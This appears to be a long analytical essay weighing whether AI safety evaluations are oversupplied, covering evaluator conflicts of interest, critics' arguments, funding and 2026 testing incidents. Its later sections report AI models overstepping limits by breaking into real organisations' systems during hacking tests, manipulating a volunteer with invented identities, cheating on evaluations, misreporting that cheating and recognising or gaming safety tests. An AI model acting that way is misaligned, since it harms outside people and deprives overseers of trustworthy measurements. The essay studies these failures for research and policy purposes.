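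METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier companies. A spokesperson added that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. The funding policy answers the crudest accusation, that companies pay for the conclusions they want, but not concerns about friendships or the free use of models that METR accepts for its research. Gyges says the free tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through RAND back to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

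AI companies and safety officials also reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating its models. They are probably right, since someone who has never trained a large model may not know where to look for signs that the training went wrong. Apollo Research suggests that an outside organisation can gather the rare expertise needed to detect scheming and use it at several companies, if outside assessment becomes normal practice. But the shortage of experts only explains why conflicts of interest are common, and does not remove the advantage a company has over an evaluator who might want to work there next year.

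*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows how easily the evaluators' own rules can miss this. The checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard includes a question about whether any evaluator also works for the company. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks, so readers could take them into account, but that question didn't require it to.

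The checklist also leaves out recent employment. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and was later credited in a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to declare the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't stop Goodfire from doing the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

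These cases show that evaluators have reasons to be gentle, but it is much harder to show that they have been. Some findings in METR's published reviews must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found embarrassing flaws in Anthropic's monitoring.

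Another review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, without altering their conclusions. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, and expected different terms in future.

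Published reviews are limited evidence of whether companies influence their evaluators. A company might never need to use a veto if evaluators avoid writing anything that would provoke one, and it might not invite an evaluator it expects to be difficult. Outsiders wouldn't see either happen. The evidence so far counts against the idea that METR says whatever Anthropic wants, but it can't rule out that METR chooses its questions or words more cautiously than it otherwise would.

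Stricter rules could reduce the problem. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make a job offer less tempting during an assessment, but it might discourage people from becoming evaluators, because AI companies pay so much more. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Disclosure is less restrictive, since an evaluator who declares a recent employer or a pending job offer can often keep working.

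## The case that evaluations are oversupplied

Evaluations are oversupplied if the next researcher or dollar would reduce more risk elsewhere. This can be true even if the work so far has been excellent. The tenth person to test models for hacking ability may find something important, but the hundredth mostly repeats what others have found. The claim also depends on where else the money would go. Some critics favor campaigns for regulation and others favor mitigation research, and evaluations could easily be oversupplied relative to one but not the other.

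A few critics make the stronger claim that evaluations do harm. If they are right, less testing would make the world safer even if the evaluators did nothing with the time saved.

Some invented numbers show how the two claims are related. Suppose evaluators catch 60% of dangerous models, and companies or governments act on half of what they catch. Testing then stops 30% of dangerous models. Hiring one more evaluator, who raises the share caught to 62%, would add one percentage point to that total. Hiring a campaigner instead, who raises the share acted on from 50% to 51%, would add only 0.6 points, so the evaluator is the better hire. But if companies and governments act on only a tenth of the findings, the same evaluator adds 0.2 points, while a campaigner who raises that tenth to 11% still adds 0.6. And if the extra testing led companies and governments to act on 48% of findings instead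 of 50%, hiring the evaluator would reduce the total to slightly below 30%.

Most of the critics' arguments are about how often anyone acts on a bad result, and they are nearly as old as the work itself. In February 2023, Ryan Kidd asked whether more evaluation teams would be good, in a post indexed under *AI Evaluations* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. The field became popular despite these doubts. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in AI safety which research excited them most, they named interpretability, governance research and "black box" evaluations, which judge a model only by its behaviour.

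### Tests without rules

Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, and thinks evaluations should receive no further investment. In February Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, complained that AI policy groups worry too much about respectability, when most lawmakers have simply never heard of the risk of extinction. A later essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, applies the complaint to evaluators. Its main argument has three premises:

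1. A test reduces risk only if a rule stops companies from building or releasing a model that does badly on it.
2. No such rule exists.
3. Work on tests takes people and attention away from getting such rules passed.

Alfour draws the first premise from the evaluators' own plans. Apollo Research's published account of how auditing could make AI safer assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after a worrying result. But the premise is too strong, because companies sometimes take precautions that no law requires, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* gives a more defensible version, arguing that testing is one of several tools, along with commitments, reputation and penalties, and is much less useful without the others.

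Test results can also help the campaigners. Alfour says ControlAI now tends to cite Palisade Research's report on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's results on blackmail. Both are propensity evaluations. One commenter who agreed with the essay wrote that the money given to METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade, which also tests models. These critics seem to object less to testing than to evaluators who won't draw political conclusions from it. Alfour searched the evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found it twice on METR's, once on Apollo's and not at all on the British institute's. This is a crude measure, but it supports the complaint that evaluators rarely talk about extinction in public.

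Several readers disputed the second premise, which is a factual claim. One of them listed laws in the EU, California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and said evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Alfour's statement that "There is no such regulation" was too sweeping even at the time, because of the EU's AI Act, and it is less accurate now that the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Alfour is mostly right about the United States, though, since even California's law sets no threshold at which a developer must hold a model back. Alfour also wrote that, as far as Alfour knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model, but the essay doesn't review what companies did with particular findings.

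The third premise has the least evidence. Non-technical AI safety work, which includes advocacy, grew fivefold between McAleese's two estimates, even as the number of evaluators rose. Advocacy might have grown faster without evaluations, but Alfour gives no example of a campaign that failed because the people it needed were testing models. Many evaluators would also be poor substitutes for campaigners, because the skills needed to build a simulated corporate network for a model to attack don't obviously carry over to persuading a senator.

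Evaluations may have diverted attention from stricter rules, even if they diverted few people. A politician who wants to do something about AI can support testing without offending anyone, and may then feel the job is done. California retreated from forbidding some model releases to requiring disclosure, which fits Alfour's account, but industry lobbying would explain it just as well.

Several readers replied that tests have to come first. One wrote that it is hard to pass a rule without the technical details needed to carry it out, and that the alternative, creating a powerful agency to work out the details later, takes more political will. Another argued that once evaluators are already at work, a law only has to make companies cooperate with them. Convergence Analysis likewise held that a shortage of reliable tests was holding back legislation. But a voluntary practice that runs smoothly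 also gives companies a reason to say that no law is needed. Nobody can observe how many laws would have passed if the evaluators had become campaigners in 2023, so this part of the argument depends on political judgement.

### Who has to prove what

Alfour's second argument would apply even if good laws existed. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Given this disagreement, Alfour argues, a company should have to prove that its research won't kill everyone before it goes ahead. Evaluators instead presume that the company may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. In his view, this moves the burden of proof from companies to the public, at the expense of taxpayers and donors. An April 2023 post in the LessWrong index made much the same point about the burden of proof.

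Who ought to carry the burden of proof is a moral question that no experiment will settle, but Alfour's factual claim that evaluators moved the burden is weak. Before 2023, a company could release an untested model without having to prove anything. One reader replied that in common-law countries an activity is legal until somebody persuades lawmakers to regulate it, so the public carried the burden from the start. The same reader compared AI with medicines in the United States. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress made drug companies prove that their products worked, building on decades of weaker rules.

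Evaluators could also, more subtly, make the existing presumption look reasonable. A government that has a testing institute may feel less need to ask companies for proof. The British institute says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to call any system "safe", but a minister or a journalist can easily miss this. Another reader of Alfour's essay worried that when an evaluator tells someone who knows little about AI that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe, the listener may relax, and may later wish the evaluator had pushed harder. The reader suggested that it might be kinder to share mainly alarming facts, but admitted that this was a shaky basis for decisions. It would also be self-defeating, because nobody would have reason to trust an evaluator who only published bad news.

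A rule requiring companies to prove their models safe might well increase the demand for tests. Companies would have to pay for the tests, and the results would support a company's case only if the tests could rule out a danger. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current methods can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, reliably forecast what later models will do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. If that's right, companies couldn't prove their models safe by testing, and the rule would work as a ban. Alfour would welcome that, but someone who thinks the risk is smaller would see it as a reason to reject the rule. The argument about the burden of proof therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous AI is.

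### Getting used to bad results

Leicht calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, but thinks the way companies use them could do harm. By the time of the essay, written around the release of OpenAI's o1, companies often published worrying test results for a new model and released it anyway. Leicht argues that each such release teaches the public and politicians to ignore the next result. If o1 causes no serious damage, opponents of regulation can point out that evaluators worried about it too.

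Leicht thinks evaluators face an awkward choice. If their results show that a model is dangerous now, they should be demanding that the company stop, and few do. If the results show only where the technology is heading, the dramatic publicity is misleading and will damage their credibility later. Leicht thinks the second is closer to the truth, and blames incentives for the misleading publicity. A frightening new ability gets headlines and advertises the model's power, so the company may welcome the coverage. How often a model misbehaves is harder to report, since "the model can do this" makes almost as good a headline when it happens 1% of the time as when it happens 50% of the time.

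The same result can also support opposite conclusions. If a model schemes after researchers have told it to pursue a goal at all costs, worried readers conclude that it can scheme, while sceptical readers attribute the scheming to the instruction. Leicht proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluators, end each assessment with a recommendation, ranging from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all. People could later check whether the warning had been justified.

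This is the best argument that extra testing could be worse than none, since it explains how more tests could make people less likely to act. Leicht does not measure this effect, and doing so would be difficult. Evidence from later events is mixed. American officials asked for hacking tests in June 2026 and outside auditors in September, so they evidently don't think evaluations are worthless. But neither measure requires a company to hold back a model after a bad result, and Leicht was worried about the habit of not acting on such results.

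Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related concern in a *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* in July 2024. Ngo regards most forecasts of AI risk as guesses, because forecasters make so many arbitrary choices that they could reach almost any answer, yet the resulting numbers look scientific. Evaluations could have the same problem, since their designers have to choose the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the passing score. Ngo would keep tests as simple as possible, so that others can see that the designers didn't arrange the result. This is good advice for a benchmark, but it is hard to follow when testing something like whether a model can replace a world-leading biologist.

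### Why donors pay for tests

Other critics have tried to explain why evaluations might attract more money than they deserve. A donor who pays for a test can point to the finished test, while theoretical research may produce nothing and a campaign may fail. AI companies also like tests and use them, so the donor sees the work put to use and stays on good terms with the companies. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes a broader complaint that doesn't single out evaluations. It compares most AI safety researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It argues that they choose problems that are easy to work on over problems that are likely to decide whether humanity survives.

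The claims about donors' motives are guesses, and most of the people who made them said so. Open Philanthropy's behaviour only partly fits them. The conditions in its 2025 call were so demanding that the call would have been a strange way to get a quick, visible product. Open Philanthropy did cite the use of its grantees' benchmarks in British and American government testing as a sign of success, but this is to be expected, because a test can't reduce risk if nobody runs it.

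Leicht points out that some donors fund both evaluators and the policy organisations that want laws to require evaluations, so the policy organisations are in effect lobbying for the evaluators' income. Leicht also mentions Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting California's SB 1047 while also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced support for the bill. These links give donors and lobbyists a reason to overvalue tests. But people can fund good work for bad reasons, so the links don't show that the tests are worth less than the alternatives.

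Another objection is that companies would build many of these tests anyway. Customers pay for models that can program and find software flaws, so companies need to measure those skills. A charity that writes another hacking test may therefore be doing work that a company would have done itself. There is a market for such tests. Anthropic buys environments for hacking tests from a specialist firm, Irregular, and it was looking at biology before any American law required it to.

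The history of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, suggests that companies are not always the first to run a kind of test. Anthropic says it began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for Cybench, and the British and American institutes had already used it on an earlier Claude model. The donor's money therefore brought this kind of testing forward by at least a few months. A critic could answer, perhaps rightly, that Anthropic would soon have built something similar, and that a donor should not subsidise a company that can afford its own tests. That objection is stronger for tests of hacking and programming in 2026 than it was in 2024, but it is much weaker for tests of whether a model deceives its developer, which hardly any customer would pay for.

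Critics also fear that public scores encourage companies to build more capable models, because companies like to announce that they do well on a test that earlier models failed. The risk depends on what the test rewards. A model trained to do well in a game that rewards lying to other players will probably become a better liar, but training it to resist disinformation could make it safer. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety evaluations in particular have sped up AI. The effect is probably small for hacking and programming, because companies already compete fiercely on both. It may be larger for unusual abilities that no company had thought to train. Evaluators can avoid most of the effect by keeping a test private.

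### Accidents during testing

In 2026 testing itself became a source of risk. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which Sam Altman called "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, from three separate incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests were hacking exercises with fictional targets. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the model connected to the internet. In one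 incident, malware that the model had published ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate accident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert person.

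The two failure rates, about one run in 12 at the institute and one in 23,500 at Anthropic, aren't comparable. The institute's figure comes from a single difficult challenge. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. Anthropic's figure comes from a huge variety of tests, and its first search missed some. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

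These events prove one of the critics' premises, that testing can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. The risk came partly from the way evaluators work. They had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions so that they could find out the most a model can do. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) found that the filters on one of its released models would have stopped the three incidents it had studied closely. Beth Barnes had warned evaluators in August 2023, in a post on managing the risks of their own work.

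Defenders of testing reply that the incidents revealed something important. AISI wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", before more capable models come into wide use. That gives the institute a little too much credit, because the test was supposed to measure hacking skill and compare two simulated networks. No evaluation was monitoring for the behaviour, which came to light because the security team noticed strange traffic leaving the building's research systems.

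Anthropic's tests had missed it too. In July the company thought that its incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

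The incidents can support either side because they show both that hacking tests are more dangerous than evaluators had assumed and that the existing tests of a model's propensities were not good enough. Spending money on another hacking test now looks less worthwhile than it did in June, while spending it on another test for recklessness looks more worthwhile.

Safer hacking evaluations will also cost more, especially for a small organisation with no security team. The institute is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended, and Anthropic has set new requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters. The tests may also become less realistic, since a real attacker has access to the internet. None of this affects laboratory trials with novices or sets of biology questions, so it is an argument only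 for fewer and better-guarded hacking evaluations.

### Evaluations compared with mitigation research

Alfour wants evaluators to move into advocacy. Careful published arguments that they should work on mitigation instead seem to be scarce. Barnett and Thiergart come fairly close when they conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. But a method that is unfit to be the main safeguard can still deserve more money if it is improving or if the main safeguard depends on it.

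Critics make similar complaints about other fields. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a strong focus on interpretability may divert resources from safety training and other measures that protect people sooner. It recommends spreading investment across several fields, including behavioural evaluation. Interpretability and evaluations have about the same number of researchers, so headcount alone can't show which is crowded.

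Counts of papers have a similar weakness. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts research by safety strategy and assigns 203 entries to the science of evaluations, 97 to training methods that keep a model within limits or make it avoid risks, and 29 to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors. These counts are not directly comparable, because the study divides mitigation into many small categories and gives the science of evaluations one large one. Even if the seven-to-one ratio of evaluations to scalable oversight were accurate, it would not show what the next paper of each kind would achieve.

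The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, which covered 105 areas of technical research. For each area they knew well, experts gave two scores from 1 to 5. One was for importance, meaning how far solving the area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm. The other was for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25, and these areas came top:

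| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
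| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues described independent evaluations of this kind as underfunded relative to the risk, and recommended funding them within two years. On its face this is evidence against oversupply, since the experts were considering how to spend additional money and mostly preferred to spend it on evaluations.

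It is weak evidence, though. Only 53 of the 515 people the researchers invited took part, so just three or four rated each evaluation area in the table. They were also rating their own specialities, and someone who has spent years on biological testing is likely to think it important. Monitoring AI agents, the only mitigation area in the top five, scored almost as well and had nine ratings, so it is arguably the most reliable result of the five.

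The size of the hypothetical grant also mattered. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including access control, the protection of model weights and a deeper understanding of how models reason. These probably need more money over more years. Testing looks attractive to a donor with $10 million partly because that is enough to fund some of it. A government with $1 billion might reasonably choose security instead.

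The definition of importance is a bigger problem. The survey asked experts to imagine that somebody had solved the area's problems and put the solutions into practice, so an expert who thought that companies ignore bad test results could still give evaluations the top score. The survey also left out policy and governance on purpose, so its results can't show whether a campaigner would have been a better use of the money than an evaluator.

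The last answers came in March 2025. Since then, the British institute has grown and the companies have promised to hire auditors, so an expert who was right to want another $10 million for evaluations at the time might well choose differently now.

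## The case that demand for evaluations is unmet

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) pointed out that companies and governments had tied expensive decisions to test results, although many of the tests they would need did not exist yet. Existing tests covered only a few of the ways each kind of harm could happen, and evaluators could not show that they had drawn out the most a model could do. Because more capable models need more tests, and harder ones, Apollo expected this shortfall, which it called the "evals gap", to grow unless somebody spent much more on closing it.

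Apollo sells evaluations, so it would probably have benefited from this spending. It based its claim about coverage on conversations with companies, other evaluators, academics and government bodies. In a footnote, Apollo says that the claim is its own interpretation of these conversations and that it did not conduct structured interviews. People who build evaluations are also likely to think more are needed. But most of Apollo's argument can be checked against what has happened in the two years since.

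### Which tests are still missing

In 2024 Apollo could point to rules that depended on tests nobody had written. The EU's AI Act classified models partly by their "high impact capabilities" without specifying what those were, and Anthropic had not finished defining the thresholds for its next level of safeguards. Both problems are smaller now. The EU's code names the risks that companies must examine, and Anthropic has a CB-2 threshold with accompanying tasks. Britain's AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, or about one every three or four weeks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

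The worst shortage now seems to be in tests of propensities. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. The July break-ins support this concern, since Anthropic's checks had not shown how reckless Mythos 5 could be.

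*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish its evaluation framework. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell what is missing from the American government's tests of hacking. Classified tests may fill some of the gaps in public testing.

Writing a good test is also slow. Apollo's example was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, which evaluators used as a rough guide to whether a model could speed up AI research. Many of the problems were too vague or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand to produce a reliable version. Apollo estimated that running an evaluation may take only about 10% of the total effort, so a funder who pays only for runs may leave most of the work for others to fund.

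### Saturation and the price of a hard test

A test that worked in 2024 may not work now. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the team considered those benchmarks "useless". Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, also quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were saturating in months.

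Armadin sells AI red-teaming, so it has a reason to criticize free alternatives. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that Cisco, which builds security models, had the same problem and wrote its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its models. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suspects that companies may be training on the test if every model scores 95%.

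Slater was talking about public benchmarks. The British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network was still informative about Claude Mythos Preview, which usually failed to finish it. Difficult tests exist, but they cost much more to build.

One customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. For a benchmark with 40 flaws, the number of challenges in Cybench, the flaws alone would cost $2 million to $4 million, which is most of the largest grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The evaluators would also have to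 choose between reporting the flaws, which would spoil the test once software makers fixed them, and leaving the public exposed.

One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. Letting a model do this to save money would be very risky after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Less time, limited access and larger computing bills

Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a new model before its release, when they used to have weeks. Several organisations often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, so they can't run large tests before the deadline. The testers were few, mostly anonymous, and had an obvious interest in better conditions, and there don't seem to be statistics on testing times. But the British institute has also warned that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify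 their results.

Evaluators lack more than time with the model. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about AVERI, reports that outside auditors rarely see training data or documentation, and that companies measure risk in such different ways that audit results are hard to compare. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to talk to staff. In September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is much better than a few days with an API, but it covers only one company.

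Short tests are a bigger problem than they used to be, because newer models' scores keep rising for longer when evaluators give them more time to work. The AI Security Institute tested AI agents with different computing budgets on seven benchmarks covering hacking, software, mathematics, academic work and healthcare. It found that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially agents built on newer models. More computing raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder.

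An earlier study by the AI Security Institute described the pattern for hacking tasks. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used in each attempt:

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b \log_2(\text{tokens})$$

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling of the token budget. To use invented numbers, suppose a model solves 30% of some hard tasks with a million tokens per attempt, and each doubling adds four percentage points. Raising the success rate to 50% takes five doublings, or 32 million tokens per attempt, and raising it to 70% takes ten, or about a billion. The curve must flatten somewhere below 100%, but evaluators may run out of money or time before they find out where.

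The institute therefore advises reading every estimate of a model's hacking risk alongside the test's budget, and warns that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester with three days and a capped connection can't spend a billion tokens per attempt, even with enough money. Such rushed tests will tend to understate a model's capabilities, probably most for the newest models.

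This supports Apollo's claim about elicitation. Apollo had compared evaluations with the search for jailbreaks. Companies look hard for jailbreaks before a release, but users still find new ones within hours or days. Similarly, a determined attacker can give a released model far more attempts than the evaluators did.

### Models that cheat and models that notice the test

A model that cheats can ruin even a careful measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes successfully half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it hid code in its draft submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR got very different results depending on how it scored the attempts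 that involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still judged, from other scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was reasonable and may well have been right. But the assessment is a good example of what Apollo predicted in 2024, that high-stakes decisions would not wait for better tests.

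*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The institute uses another AI system to look for cheating and reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, which adds to the work on every test.

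More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, so the institute thinks cheating depends partly on how companies train them. If so, developers could reduce evaluators' workload by training models that cheat less. They may have started to do this. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

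In June, METR explained why it might not be reassured if a later model misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's misbehaviour was clumsy and visible, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. The later model might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not determine which.

*LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, by flyingpenguin, argues that people have known since 1960 that optimising for a measure leads to gaming it, and that METR presents this as new to justify more access and a permanent role for evaluators. The historical point is fair, and METR does want more access. But gaming can still distort new evaluations, and the British institute, which doesn't depend on METR for its data, has had to deal with it too.

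Models have also become better at recognising tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that in June the lab Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that this awareness had risen in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

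A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can improve its behaviour. In a task that tempted it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls the result very tentative, because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

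In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description moved its success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The two studies may be compatible, since the sentence shown to Fable 5.2 revealed what the benchmark measured.

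Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't correct for it by always assuming the worst. It also gives companies an excuse to dismiss a bad result, because they can say the model knew nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the British institute's July accident, suggests that they shouldn't. It found that Mythos 5 often reasoned invalidly that its human targets were part of a simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The study recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

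### Which shortages more researchers would relieve

The 2026 evidence mostly supports Apollo's claim of a gap. It supports hiring more evaluators less strongly, because several of the shortages have little to do with how many people are available.

| Shortage | Main cause | What another researcher would change |
|---|---|---|
| People | More models to test and more transcripts to check | Quite a lot, especially at small organisations |
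| Skill | Few people understand both a threat and how companies train models | Little, unless the recruit already has the expertise |
| Time | Companies choose their release dates | Very little |
| Access | Companies decide what outsiders may see | Almost nothing |
| Computing power | New models keep improving over long attempts | Nothing without a larger budget |
| Scientific method | Nobody has a settled way to measure maximum ability or propensities | Possibly the most, but slowly |

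Extra people could even make access worse if they work for another organisation that has to share the same capped connection. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from companies letting evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". If Chan is right, a law guaranteeing outside evaluators three weeks of testing and a generous computing allowance would improve testing more than a hundred recruits would. Evaluators therefore have a reason to want some of the regulation that their critics are campaigning for.

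Evaluations work is short of people with specialised skills. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the team that built the model, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. By that standard, a newcomer who can write biology test questions adds much less than an engineer who has trained a large model, and the engineer is much harder to recruit because they would have to be hired away from an AI company.

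Evaluators now also need security specialists. After its July accident, the British institute stopped its most dangerous hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after several of its teams had improved security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, the largest government evaluator lacked enough safe places to run its existing tests.

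Additional researchers would probably help most by improving the scientific methods used in evaluations. In 2025 AISI published a procedure for elicitation experiments, methods for analysing transcripts, and statistical tools for checking whether an AI system that grades answers is reliable. Other evaluators can use work like this, so one good researcher can improve many organisations' tests. But few of the people who can write a benchmark can do this kind of research well.

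### Why there can be too many tests and too few

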